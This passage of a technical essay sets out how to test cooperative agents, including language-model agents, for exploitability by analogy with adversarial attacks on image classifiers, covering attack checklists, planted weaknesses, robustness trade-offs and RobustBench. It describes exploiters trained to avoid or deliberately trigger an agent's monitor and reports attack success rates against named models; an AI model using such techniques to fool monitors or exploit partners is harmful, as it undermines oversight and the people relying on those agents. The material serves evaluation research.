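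Researchers who attack classifiers face the same ambiguity, and Carlini and colleagues put together a list of checks that a working attack should pass. They warn against following it mindlessly, since a useless defence could pass every check and some of the strongest defences don't. But each item is there because it would have exposed a flaw in several evaluations. Most of the checks have a counterpart for exploiters:

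| Attack on a classifier | Exploiter of an agent |
|---|---|
| With no limit on the changes, the attack always succeeds. | Against always-cooperate, the exploiter learns to defect in every round and gains 2 points. |
| A larger pixel budget never lowers the success rate. | More training, more memory or longer messages never lower the gain. |
| Doubling the number of steps doesn't raise the success rate. | Doubling the training doesn't raise the gain. |
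| The attack succeeds more often than random changes do. | The exploiter gains at least as much as random and scripted partners. |
| An attack that uses the network's weights beats one that doesn't. | An exploiter with the agent's weights earns at least as much as one that sees only past play. |
| The attack succeeds when the defence's random choices are fixed. | The exploiter earns at least as much when the agent's random draws are the same in every match. |
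| The attack breaks the same network without the defence. | The exploiter profits from the same model as it was before its training in robustness. |

In the second row, a falling gain is a warning sign only when the game itself has stayed the same. A larger pixel budget permits everything that a smaller one does, so the best attack can't get worse. The same is true of more memory or messages, because an exploiter can ignore what it doesn't need. But lengthening the match changes the game. Retaliation then hurts the exploiter more, which can lower the gain, as it does against tit-for-tat.

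The check against scripted partners takes little compute and can give surprising results. *Learning to Contest* (Savcı, 2026) trained teams of six agents to share a resource fairly. In each step, an agent can claim the resource or leave it. A single claimant gets all of it, but if several claim it, part is wasted and they split the rest. Savcı froze the team and tested it with two selfish agents: a newly trained exploiter and a script that claims the resource in every step. A score of 1 means the selfish agent got no more than its fair share, and 6 means it took everything.

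When 90% of a contested resource went to waste, the trained exploiter scored about 1.2 and the script 3.93. The team punished selfish claims by claiming the resource too, and the exploiter had learned to hold back until the last quarter of the match, when little time was left to punish it. The script ignored the punishment. Part of the difference may come from how Savcı measures exploitation. The exploiter trained to collect as much as possible, but the score is its share of what all six agents collected, and a partner that causes a lot of waste can have a large share of a small total. Even so, a reader who saw only the 1.2 would badly underestimate what a stubborn partner can do to this team, so Savcı reports the worse of the two results.

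The check in the first row of the table only partly applies to exploiters. With a large enough pixel budget, an attack must succeed against any classifier, including the one under test, but an exploiter with unlimited resources may still gain nothing from a good agent. The tester therefore has to run the check on a different agent, such as always-cooperate. If the exploiter fails to take 5 points a round from always-cooperate, its training is broken. If it succeeds, the software works, but this is little evidence that the exploiter could find a subtle weakness in the agent under test, because always-cooperate is about the easiest target there is.

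### Planting a weakness

A tester can check whether a search is strong enough by putting a known weakness into the system and seeing whether the search finds it. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) developed such a test for image classifiers in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. For each picture, they make many slightly altered copies well inside the perturbation budget and at least one copy at its edge. They keep the whole network except its last layer and train a new last layer to tell the two groups apart. The new classifier gives one answer for the original picture and the other for the copy at the edge, so the tester knows that an alteration within the budget can change the answer. An attack that can't find such an alteration is too weak to show that the original network is robust.

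They applied the test to the published evaluations of thirteen defences and required an attack to succeed on at least 95% of pictures. Eleven of the evaluations failed. In one case, the attack found the planted weakness only 4% of the time. The code let part of the network change during the attack when it should have stayed fixed. After the researchers corrected this and raised the attack steps from 20 to 75, the attack found the planted weakness every time. It also cut the real defence's accuracy from the reported 60.15% to 1% or less.

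The same idea works for agents. Suppose the agent under test plays tit-for-tat, or something close to it. The tester adds a small program that watches the match and overrides the agent's moves in one situation: if the partner has cooperated in each of the first n rounds, the agent cooperates for the rest of the match whatever happens. The best partner then cooperates n times and defects from there on. Its gain is 2 × 0.9ⁿ points a round, since it gets 5 points instead of 3 in every round after the nth. The number n sets the difficulty:

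| Cooperative rounds needed | Gain for a partner that finds the weakness | Chance that a partner choosing at random starts with that many |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.46 | 1 in 8 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 1 in 1,048,576 |

Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds. The tester then compares the attack with random guessing. If random guesses do nearly as well, the test was too easy to be informative. With a budget of 100,000 matches, and allowing for those that end too soon, a partner that chose at random would set off the ten-round weakness about 34 times but would have only about a 1% chance of ever setting off the twenty-round one. An exploiter that finds the twenty-round weakness has therefore shown some skill at searching, but finding the three-round weakness is almost no evidence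 of skill.

The tester should plant the weakness in the agent under test and change as little else as possible. Zimmermann and colleagues kept all the earlier layers of the network so that whatever had hindered the attack would still hinder it. For a language-model agent, this means overriding only its moves and leaving its messages and random choices unchanged. Planting the weakness in a short tit-for-tat program would be easier but would show only that the search works against short programs.

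Some agents also have a monitor, such as a filter that breaks off talks with a suspicious partner. Similarly, some classifiers have detectors that reject altered pictures, and Zimmermann and colleagues use two tests to check whether an attack can deal with such a detector. In the first, the attack has to find a planted weakness without setting off the detector. An attack that ignores the detector may still pass, because the detector may rarely react in the modified task. The second test therefore requires the attack to find a weakness that does set off the detector. One published attack succeeded 26% of the time on the first test and 63% on the second. The researchers replaced it with an attack that took the detector into account, which scored 99% and cut the defence's accuracy from 99% to below 12%. An exploiter should likewise be able both to avoid an agent's monitor and to trigger it on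 purpose.

Passing such a test is necessary but not sufficient. Two of the thirteen evaluations passed although they were flawed. In one, even random changes found the planted weakness more than three-quarters of the time, and the researchers couldn't make the test any harder. In the other, the attack itself worked, but the designers had set it to move pictures away from the label the network gave instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The test missed this because the modified classifier never mislabels the original picture. A test on agents would similarly miss an error that occurs only with the real agent, such as using one prompt while training the exploiter and another in the final matches.

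Finding a planted weakness shows only that the search can find weaknesses of that kind. An exploiter may detect that an agent has stopped retaliating but never discover that the same agent believes any claim about a rival offer. If the threat model allows messages, the tester should plant at least one weakness that depends on the moves and one that depends on what the partner writes.

### Ways an exploiter can fail against a weak agent

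When an exploiter fails a check, the tester needs to find out why. Some obstacles leave the agent's weakness in place but remove the signal that would lead the search to it, much as hidden gradients can in a classifier.

A search may fail because the exploiter is rewarded too rarely to learn. Timbers and colleagues trained exploiters against a chess program at different stages of its training. They could exploit the program after 50,000 training steps, but not after 100,000 or more. They believe the exploiter never won a game against the later versions, so it had nothing to learn from. Those versions may still have been exploitable, and training the exploiter against weaker opponents first, as Wang and colleagues did in Go, might have shown it. The problem is milder in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where players score points in every round. It is more serious in a negotiation that gives no reward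 until both sides sign, and for weaknesses that appear late in a match. Only about 12% of matches last longer than 20 rounds, so an exploiter would seldom be rewarded for exploiting the twenty-round weakness described above.

Randomness can hide a real gain. At a continuation probability of 0.9, match length has a standard deviation of about 9.5 rounds. If a partner earns 3 points every round, its match totals have a standard deviation of about 28 points, and its average over 800 matches still has a standard error of about 1 point. A gain of 0.2 points a round adds only 2 points to the average match. Most of this noise disappears if the tester draws the match lengths once and uses them for both the exploiter and the reference strategy. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* uses a similar method in training, comparing games that share the same random events. Without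 this method, learning stalled in the paper's game with messages.

Agents that randomise their moves cause a related problem, because an exploiter may try a good move, get an unlucky response and learn to avoid that move. Averaging over many matches helps, as averaging over random draws did in the attacks on randomised classifiers.

An exploiter may also remember too little. Imagine an exploiter of tit-for-two-tats that has no memory at all, so that it can learn only how often to defect. If it defects with probability p in each round, its average payoff per round is

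3 + 2p − 0.81 × (3p² + p³)

The exploiter gains 2p from defecting, and the last term is what it loses to retaliation after two defections in a row. It does best by defecting in 35% of rounds, which earns 3.37 points. The training would converge, ten different starts would give the same result, and doubling the compute would change nothing. The tester would then report a gain of 0.37 when the true value is 1.05. An exploiter that remembered just its own last move could learn to alternate between cooperating and defecting and get the rest of the gain. To catch this, the tester has to give the exploiter more memory and see whether the gain rises.

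When the exploiter is a language model, its messages can degenerate during training. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* reports this problem in cooperative agents. When its training method was applied to a different model, Olmo3 7B, the output became malformed after roughly 400 training steps in all three runs. An exploiter in that state would earn little, even against an agent that believes every lie. A report should therefore give the share of the exploiter's messages and moves that were valid, and if the exploiter's output collapsed, the tester should go back to a copy saved before that happened.

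### Taking the worst exploiter in each scenario

A thorough search produces several exploiters, and a language-model agent usually has to face them in several scenarios. The order in which the tester combines the results makes a difference. Suppose an agent always cooperates in a story about neighbours sharing water, but plays tit-for-two-tats in a story about two companies, although the payoffs are the same. The table shows the gain of the two partners from the beginning of this section:

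| Exploiter | Water | Companies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects in every round | 2.00 | −1.24 | 0.38 |
| Alternates | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Higher gain in each scenario | 2.00 | 1.05 | 1.53 |

The tester should take the highest gain in each scenario and then average these gains, because a real partner can see which scenario it is in and would defect constantly over water and alternate in business. This gives an exploitability of 1.53. Averaging each exploiter's gains first and then picking the exploiter with the higher average gives 1.05. Taking the highest gain in each scenario first can never give a lower figure, because that gain is at least as high as any single exploiter's gain in the same scenario.

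Carlini and colleagues make the same recommendation for classifiers, where a picture counts as robust only if it survives every attack. They add that combining attacks often makes little difference, because the strongest attack alone gives nearly the same result. Combining them may matter more for agents. Jain and colleagues pooled the results of three language models used as attackers and found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best attacker found alone.

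Timbers and colleagues tested two search methods in a simplified version of no-limit Texas hold'em, using players whose exploitability they could calculate. Against a player that always calls, their learned exploiter found 69% of the possible winnings, and an older method with built-in poker knowledge found 99.1%. Against a player that moves at random, the learned exploiter found 98.9% and the older method 64.6%. Either method alone would have underestimated one player's exploitability by about a third, but the better result for each player is nearly exact. The methods complement each other because they work very differently. Ten exploiters that differ only in their random starting weights would probably miss more of the same weaknesses.

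The results for each scenario are worth publishing alongside the average. In the tests by Jain and colleagues, attackers succeeded about equally often overall against Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%). But in one scenario, they succeeded 60% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 7% of the time against GPT-5.4. The overall figures wouldn't help someone who planned to use an agent in that kind of situation.

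The risk of keeping lucky results grows with the number of exploiters and scenarios. The 60% and the 7% were each measured over about 15 attempts, and the confidence interval for the 60% runs from 36% to 80%. With ten exploiters and 20 scenarios, a tester makes 200 such measurements, so the best exploiter in each scenario needs to be tested again in new matches, as in step 5 of the procedure.

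## Showing what robustness costs in cooperation

After a thorough search for exploiters, a tester can report how cooperative and how exploitable an agent is, just as papers on classifiers report clean and robust accuracy. These two numbers don't show how cooperative the agent would have been without training to resist exploitation. Papers on classifiers usually leave out the equivalent baseline too, and Bunzel built *VanillaBench* to provide it.

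### What papers on robust classifiers leave out

Suppose a paper reports that its robust network labels 84% of clean pictures correctly. If the same network scores 86% after ordinary training, robust training lowered its accuracy by 2 points, but if it scores 94%, the drop was 10 points. Bunzel found that papers rarely report the network's accuracy after ordinary training, partly because researchers compare a new robust model with earlier robust models.

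Bunzel took 186 robust models from the leaderboard of Croce and colleagues and looked up the clean accuracy of networks with ordinary training. The models fall into four tracks, each a collection of pictures with a perturbation limit. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes, and ImageNet is a larger collection with a thousand. The table gives the average number of points by which the robust models fall short:

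| Track | Robust models | Behind the best ordinary model | Behind the same or a similar network | Behind exactly the same network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each value limited | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, total change limited | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, each value limited | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, each value limited | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The best ordinary model is usually a different and more powerful network, so the first comparison combines the accuracy lost to robustness with the accuracy lost to an older design. The last two columns are more informative, but Bunzel found an exact match for only 90 models and used a related network for another 94.

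Bunzel appears to have compared a CIFAR-100 result with a stand-in's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a much easier task with ten classes instead of a hundred. The most robust model in the CIFAR-100 track has 75.13% clean accuracy, and Bunzel puts it 20.21 points behind its stand-in, which implies a baseline of 95.34%. The paper gives exactly that accuracy for the same stand-in on CIFAR-10, while the median baseline on CIFAR-100 is only 80.75%. The average gap of 17.5 points is therefore probably too large. The figure of 14.0 is safer, although it rests on just ten models.

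Even an exact match can mislead when two teams trained the two networks with different data and settings. It is better for one team to train both, as Zhang and colleagues did on CIFAR-10. Their ordinary network reached 95.29% clean accuracy, and two robust versions reached 88.64% and 84.92%, which is 6.7 and 10.4 points lower. But they mention the 95.29% only in a passage about a different attack and omit it from their main results table.

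### Must a robust classifier be less accurate?

When a robust model has lower clean accuracy than a standard one, the training method may be poor, or the loss may be unavoidable because robustness always reduces accuracy. Researchers have argued since 2018 about whether it does.

Zhang and colleagues show what the trade-off looks like in practice. Their training method, TRADES, adds two terms together and makes the sum as small as possible. One is the ordinary loss on clean pictures. The other is a penalty for how far the network's output can change when the picture changes within the perturbation budget. A weight sets how much the penalty counts, and they trained networks on CIFAR-10 with ten different weights, including these:

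| Weight on robustness | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

At first, robustness improves with little loss of clean accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 11.2 points of accuracy under attack and lowers clean accuracy by 1.8 points. Raising it from 4 to 5 adds 0.4 points under attack and lowers clean accuracy by 1.2. Accuracy under attack varies by about 0.3 points at that weight, so the 0.4-point gain may be due to chance.

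Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argued that the trade-off is unavoidable for some data. In their example, every input has a label of +1 or −1 and one strong feature that equals the label 95% of the time. Each input also has many weak features, say 10,000, that vary randomly around 0.03 times the label with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time.

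An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can move the average of the weak features from 0.03 to −0.03, which makes its sign wrong 99.9% of the time. The same shift only moves the strong feature from 1 to 0.94. A classifier can therefore rely on the strong feature and score 95% with or without an attack, or rely on the weak features and score 99.9% on clean inputs but close to 0% under attack.

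A better classifier can't avoid this trade-off. The attack makes a positive input with a correct strong feature look just like a clean negative input with a wrong strong feature. The classifier has to give both the same answer, so it gets one of them wrong. The first kind makes up 95% of positive inputs and the second 5% of negative ones, so each percentage point of clean error allows at most 95/5 = 19 points of robust accuracy. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. More training data wouldn't help, because the limit holds even for a classifier built with perfect knowledge of the distribution.

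Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that photographs aren't like this. They measured how far each picture in four standard collections is from the nearest picture with a different label. In CIFAR-10, any two training pictures with different labels differ by at least 0.21 in some colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual attack changes each value by at most 0.031. An attacked picture is therefore within 0.031 of its own class and at least 0.18 from every other, so a classifier that picks the nearest class has perfect clean and robust accuracy.

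Building that classifier requires knowing where every possible picture of each class lies, whereas a real network learns from a sample. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that learning from a sample causes the difficulty. One TRADES network was 91% accurate under attack on the pictures it had trained on, but only 49% accurate on new ones. They then added dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training so that it memorises less. On a collection of pictures of house numbers, a TRADES network improved from 91.9% clean accuracy and 54.4% under attack to 94.1% and 62.4%. Both accuracies rose, so the first network can't have been at the limit of what was possible.

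Extra training pictures help in a similar way. In the 2021 leaderboard of Croce and colleagues, the best model trained with extra data had 92.2% clean accuracy and 66.6% accuracy under attack, compared with 88.5% and 64.6% for the best model trained without it. But they note that every highly robust model on the leaderboard still had noticeably lower clean accuracy than models with ordinary training.

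Part of the remaining gap may come from the perturbation budget. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90% however large the networks become. It estimates that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some attacked pictures no longer fit their original labels. The distances Yang and colleagues measured don't rule this out, because they are distances between existing photographs, and a picture can stop looking like a frog long before it matches any photograph of a truck.

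Recent theory supports both sides under different assumptions. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, build on Nakkiran's suggestion that robust classifiers lose accuracy when they are too simple. They consider every way of dividing the inputs into two classes, and prove that the boundary of the most robust division lies close to that of the most accurate one. The distance between them is at most proportional to the attack budget ε if the accurate boundary is smooth, and to √ε if it has corners. The theorem limits how far the boundary moves, but not the number of errors. For pictures with 3,072 values and a budget of 0.031, their condition for finite samples also requires more than 10^6,900 pictures.

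By contrast, *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, except in a special case of its setting, adversarial training reduces clean accuracy by a fixed amount even with unlimited data. The classes in that setting overlap, as they do in Tsipras and colleagues' example.

The trade-off between clean and robust accuracy is unavoidable for some overlapping classes, but nobody has shown that it is unavoidable for ordinary photographs. It persists with current training methods, and *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes it as hard to handle.

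### A straight line in a single round

A single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma has the same structure as the example with strong and weak features. The agent must move before learning anything about its partner, so it cannot tell a cooperative partner from a defector and has to treat both the same way.

The probability p of cooperating fully describes a strategy for a single round. Against a defector, with the usual payoffs, the agent gets 0 points if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it averages 1 − p. Its loss, relative to the 1 point it could guarantee by defecting, is therefore p. Its rate of cooperation with a copy of itself is also p. If we plot loss against cooperation, all possible agents lie on a straight line, and each increase of 10 percentage points in cooperation increases the loss against a defector by 0.1 points. No training method can produce an agent off the line unless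 the agent can learn something about its partner before moving, for example by reading its program.

The line is straight only if we measure cooperativeness by actions. If we measure it by payoff, the trade-off remains but the line curves. An agent that cooperates with probability p averages 1 + 3p − p² points against its copy, so one that cooperates half the time earns 2.25, slightly more than halfway between 1 and 3.

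Repeating the game weakens the trade-off because the agent can learn from its partner's earlier moves. Tit-for-tat always cooperates with a copy of itself, yet it loses just 0.1 points a round to a partner that always defects when matches last ten rounds on average, and 0.01 when they last a hundred. In long matches without mistakes, an agent can therefore be almost fully cooperative and almost impossible to exploit.

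### Forgiveness when agents make mistakes

The trade-off returns when agents make mistakes. Suppose 1% of an agent's moves are the opposite of what it intended, perhaps because a language model formats its answer badly. When two copies of tit-for-tat play each other, one accidental defection makes them take turns defecting until another mistake occurs. That mistake is as likely to lead to mutual defection as to mutual cooperation.

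The usual remedy is to forgive some defections. Let f be the share of the partner's defections that the agent forgives. After a defection, it then cooperates with probability

b = 0.99·f + 0.01·(1 − f)

where the second term covers accidental cooperation. After the partner cooperates, the agent cooperates with probability 0.99. In a long match between two copies, the rate of cooperation x settles where one round reproduces it in the next:

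x = 0.99·x + b·(1 − x), so x = b ÷ (b + 0.01)

Against a partner that defects in every round, the agent cooperates at rate b and loses b points a round. The last two columns of the table give the partner's best response and what it earns per round:

| Defections forgiven | Cooperation with a copy | Loss to a constant defector | Best response | Partner then earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.01 | cooperate every round | 2.97 |
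| 10% | 92% | 0.11 | cooperate every round | 2.97 |
| 33% | 97% | 0.34 | alternate | 2.99 |
| 100% | 99% | 0.99 | defect every round | 4.96 |

The curve has the same shape as the one for TRADES. When an agent goes from forgiving no defections to forgiving 10% of them, cooperation rises by 42 percentage points and its payoff against a defector falls by 0.10 points a round. Going from forgiving a third of defections to forgiving all of them raises cooperation by 2 percentage points and lowers that payoff by 0.65 points a round.

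The agent looks better against a partner that maximises its own payoff than against one that always defects. Up to about 32% forgiveness, such a partner earns the most by cooperating in every round, so the agent can raise its cooperation from 50% to 97% without making defection profitable. Beyond that point, the partner earns more by alternating between defecting and cooperating. The gain is less than 0.02 points a round at 33% forgiveness, but above about 60% the partner earns the most by always defecting.

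The exploiter's gain is misleading in the first row when tit-for-tat is the reference strategy. A tit-for-tat partner gets into feuds with the unforgiving agent and averages only 2.25 points, even if it makes no mistakes. An unconditional cooperator earns 2.97, so the formula gives a gain of 0.72 even though the best exploiter here always cooperates. This is another reason to publish both terms of the gain and describe what the best exploiter does.

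The benefit of forgiveness also depends on match length. When matches average ten rounds, long feuds rarely have time to develop, and unforgiving tit-for-tat still cooperates with its copy 92% of the time. A tester who used only short matches could conclude that forgiveness isn't worth the exploitation it allows.

Agents can do better than this curve. All four agents look only at the partner's last move, so they can't tell a provocation from a justified punishment. Contrite tit-for-tat, a strategy from game theory, also keeps track of who defected without provocation. If it defects by accident, it accepts one retaliation without striking back, and both players then return to cooperation. By the same kind of calculation, it cooperates with its copy about 98% of the time and loses only 0.01 points a round to a constant defector. It cooperates more than the first three agents in the table and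 loses no more than any of them. The extra loss that came with forgiveness was therefore largely due to the agents' simplicity, as Nakkiran had suggested for robust classifiers. But contrite tit-for-tat works only if both players see the same moves. If each can misread what the other did, they may disagree about whose defection was unprovoked.

### Chicken and Stag Hunt

Calculations like these are possible because the strategies are simple. Lee and colleagues report some of the few experiments that measure both learning agents' success with other agents and their exploitability. Their method, DUOS, trains a rule that an agent uses to revise its strategy after each match. They trained one rule on the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma and used it unchanged in Chicken and Stag Hunt. For comparison, they trained separate rules on those two games.

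In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each chooses to swerve or go straight. If both swerve, each gets 3 points. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. If neither swerves, they crash and each gets 0. In Stag Hunt, two players each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. If both hunt the stag, each gets 4 points. If only one hunts the stag, that player gets 0 and the other gets 3.

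The table gives average points per round. The tournament score is an agent's own average against five other methods. Exploitability is the gain of a newly trained exploiter, with tit-for-tat as the reference strategy. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two rules, based on five training runs of each:

| Game and measure | Rule trained on this game | Rule from the Prisoner's Dilemma | Difference |
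|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken, tournament score | 2.105 | 1.810 | 0.218 to 0.371 |
| Chicken, score with a copy | 2.903 | 2.920 | −0.033 to −0.001 |
| Chicken, exploitability | 0.885 | 0.020 | 0.849 to 0.880 |
| Stag Hunt, tournament score | 3.667 | 3.415 | 0.190 to 0.314 |
| Stag Hunt, score with a copy | 3.905 | 3.803 | 0.060 to 0.146 |
| Stag Hunt, exploitability | 0.022 | 0.035 | −0.027 to 0.001 |

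In Chicken, the rule trained on the game scores higher in the tournament than the transferred rule but is far more exploitable, because it gives way to partners that keep going straight. Against one such partner, M-FOS, a program trained to influence how its opponents learn, the Chicken rule averages 0.98 points and M-FOS about 3.87. The transferred rule does not give way, so it and M-FOS mostly crash, averaging 0.11 and 0.30 points respectively. Giving way also raises the scores of the Chicken rule's rivals, so it finished third of six, while the transferred rule finished first despite its lower score.

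The agent loses less with the Chicken rule, although a reader who saw only the exploitability scores would probably choose the transferred rule. A driver who always swerves gets at least 1 point. Against M-FOS, the Chicken rule falls short of that by 0.02 points and the transferred rule by 0.89. The transferred rule is hard to profit from because an agent using it accepts crashes. This is sensible if partners learn to stop pushing, but otherwise the agent keeps losing points. M-FOS apparently didn't learn to stop in the 50 matches of the tournament.

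Whether the Chicken results show a trade-off between robustness and cooperation also depends on how cooperativeness is defined. The two rules do almost equally well with copies of themselves, but they treat aggressive partners differently. With those partners, the joint payoff is 4.85 points a round for the Chicken rule and 0.41 for the transferred one. If cooperativeness means joint payoff with aggressive partners, the Chicken rule is much more cooperative and is more exploitable as a result. There is hardly any trade-off if it means joint payoff with partners willing to cooperate.

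No trade-off appeared in Stag Hunt. The rule trained on that game did better in the tournament and with its copy, and it was no more exploitable as far as the experiment could tell. This is because a player who abandons a willing stag hunter gets 3 points instead of 4, so the best response to a cooperator is to cooperate. In Chicken, by contrast, a player who goes straight against a partner that always swerves gets 4 instead of 3. The loss of cooperation from robustness therefore depends on the game, and an average over several games could hide a large loss in one of them.

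### Curves, baselines and intervals

Most methods for making an agent robust have an adjustable setting, such as the share of defections the agent forgives, the share of training matches it plays against exploiters, or the wording of an instruction to be careful. A report should plot the agent's cooperativeness against its exploitability at several settings.

A single pair of cooperation and loss scores is hard to interpret. Suppose one team reports an agent with 92% cooperation and a loss of 0.11, and another reports 97% and 0.34. Both agents could be the same strategy with different amounts of forgiveness. If each team plots a curve of cooperation against loss, readers can see whether one method beats the other over the whole range. The frontier is the set of agents for which no other agent is both more cooperative and less exploitable. Contrite tit-for-tat would appear as a clear advance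 on that plot, while changing an agent's forgiveness would only move it along the old curve.

The tester has to search equally hard for exploiters at every setting. If an exploiter gets stuck during training at one setting, the agent there will look more robust than it is, and the result can be mistaken for a breakthrough. The tester can catch this error by running the best exploiters from neighbouring settings against that agent.

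The plot also needs the matched baseline, which is the same model without the training that made it robust. Ideally, the baseline gets an equal amount of additional training of an ordinary kind, since any further training can change how a model behaves. Lee and colleagues come close to this. They trained some rules against exploiters in six extra stages and compared each with its own earlier version:

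| Game and measure | Before | After | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching Pennies, exploitability | 0.376 | 0.144 | −0.292 to −0.171 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, exploitability | 0.106 | 0.078 | −0.114 to 0.057 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, tournament score | 2.162 | 2.182 | −0.151 to 0.191 |

In Matching Pennies, a zero-sum game of guessing the other player's choice, the extra training clearly worked. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, average exploitability fell slightly, but only three of the five runs showed a drop, and the interval for the change includes zero. The tournament score hardly changed. These data are equally consistent with no improvement, though a reader who saw no intervals might conclude that the agent had become about a quarter less exploitable without lowering its tournament score. The earlier versions trained for 800 steps and the later ones for 2,000, so some of the change in Matching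 Pennies could come from longer training.

These intervals cover differences between training runs of the agent, but they can't show whether the exploiter was good enough. Lee and colleagues trained a new exploiter for each measurement, using the same random seed for the rules they compared. The exploitability of 0.020 in Chicken could therefore be the result of an unlucky search, although the same procedure did find a weakness in the other rule in that game, with an exploitability of 0.885. A report should give one interval for repeated training of the agent and show separately how the results vary across several exploiters.

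It is tempting to combine cooperation and exploitability into a single score, especially for a ranking. Bunzel deliberately avoids this for accuracy and robustness, because any weighting hides information. The forgiveness curve shows what would go missing. Suppose that some share of an agent's partners defect in every round and the rest are copies of the agent. Which of the four agents earns the most then depends on that share:

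| Partners that always defect | Most successful agent |
|---|---|
| Under 3% | forgives everything |
| 3% to 21% | forgives a third of defections |
| 21% to 87% | forgives a tenth |
| Over 87% | forgives nothing |

Each of the four agents is the best choice for some users. A combined score depends on a guess about which partners the agent will meet, and a company that runs an agent among its own departments should make a different guess from one that lets it bargain with strangers. The guess can also go out of date, because partners respond to the agent. An agent that forgives everything does best when fewer than 3% of partners defect, but a defector paired with it earns 4.96 points a round, while a cooperator earns 2.97. Once partners find this out, the share of defectors is unlikely to stay below 3%.

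## Running a shared leaderboard

Readers may be unable to compare two teams' agents, even from honest curves of cooperation against exploitability, if each team trained its own exploiters until its computing budget ran out. A leaderboard puts every entry through the same test. The best-known one for robust image classifiers is RobustBench, which Croce and colleagues started in 2020.

### What RobustBench reports

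In April 2026, the CIFAR-10 leaderboard for the budget of 8/255 listed 98 robust models and one network with ordinary training. A few of the entries show how its columns work:

| Rank | Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large network trained with 300 million synthetic pictures | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| 2 | The same network with the MeanSparse operation added | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
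| 3 | Smaller network trained with 300 million synthetic pictures | 93.11% | 71.59% | 71.59% |
| 16 | Stable Neural ODE | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| 79 | Method of Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| 94 | k-Winners-Take-All | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |
| 99 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The leaderboard tests every entry with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. It ranks models by the lowest accuracy that any attack has produced, which appears in the last column. Another column flags entries whose AutoAttack result may be unreliable, and another marks models trained on extra images, which tend to raise both clean and robust accuracy. The leaderboard includes only one undefended network, so it lacks the matched baselines that Bunzel later collected.

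The second row shows why the last column is needed. MeanSparse is an operation that its designers insert into a finished network. Under AutoAttack it seems to add 1.6 points of robust accuracy, and Bunzel, relying on the AutoAttack column, called the resulting model the most robust. But a fitted attack, which approximated the operation when computing gradients, cut accuracy to 73.10%, 0.6 points below that of the network without MeanSparse. The designers also added MeanSparse to another CIFAR-10 network and to one on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list. AutoAttack showed gains of 1.0 and 2.1 points, but the fitted attack showed losses of 2.1 and 0.4. All these accuracies are upper bounds, so the losses don't prove that MeanSparse does harm, but they remove the evidence that it helps.

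Stable Neural ODE would rank fifth by its AutoAttack score, but it dropped to sixteenth because images designed to fool the network it was built on fooled it more often than that score indicated.

Croce and colleagues run AutoAttack themselves instead of accepting the designers' figures. Entrants must describe their method in a public paper and hand over the trained network, though they needn't publish the network. A designer who supplies only a score can get a temporary entry marked as unverified. Anyone may then submit a stronger attack on any model. An earlier site, RobustML, relied entirely on volunteers for its attacks, and too few came forward. With AutoAttack, every model has a reasonable score from the start, and outside attacks can only lower it.

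### Four attacks in sequence

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) designed AutoAttack so that testers wouldn't have to choose settings, since badly chosen settings had spoiled many earlier tests. Its first two attacks are forms of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size, starting at twice the budget. At set checkpoints, if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, they halve the step size and return to the best picture found so far.

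These two attacks differ in the loss they try to raise. The first uses the ordinary loss, whose gradient nearly vanishes when a classifier is very confident. The second uses a ratio of the classifier's scores for different labels. In its basic form, for a picture that the classifier still gets right, the attack tries to shrink

(z₁ − z₂) ÷ (z₁ − z₃)

where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the three highest scores. Scores of 9, 6 and 3 give 0.5. If a designer multiplies all scores by 100, every label stays the same, but the classifier becomes so confident that a computer rounds the ordinary gradient to zero. The ratio is still 0.5, so the second attack still works.

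The third attack, called FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, ignores gradients and tries random changes, keeping those that help. Each attack works only on the pictures that the earlier ones failed to break. Croce and Hein also ran each attack separately, with these results for three of the defences:

| Accuracy | Mądry and colleagues | Adversarial interpolation training | k-Winners-Take-All |
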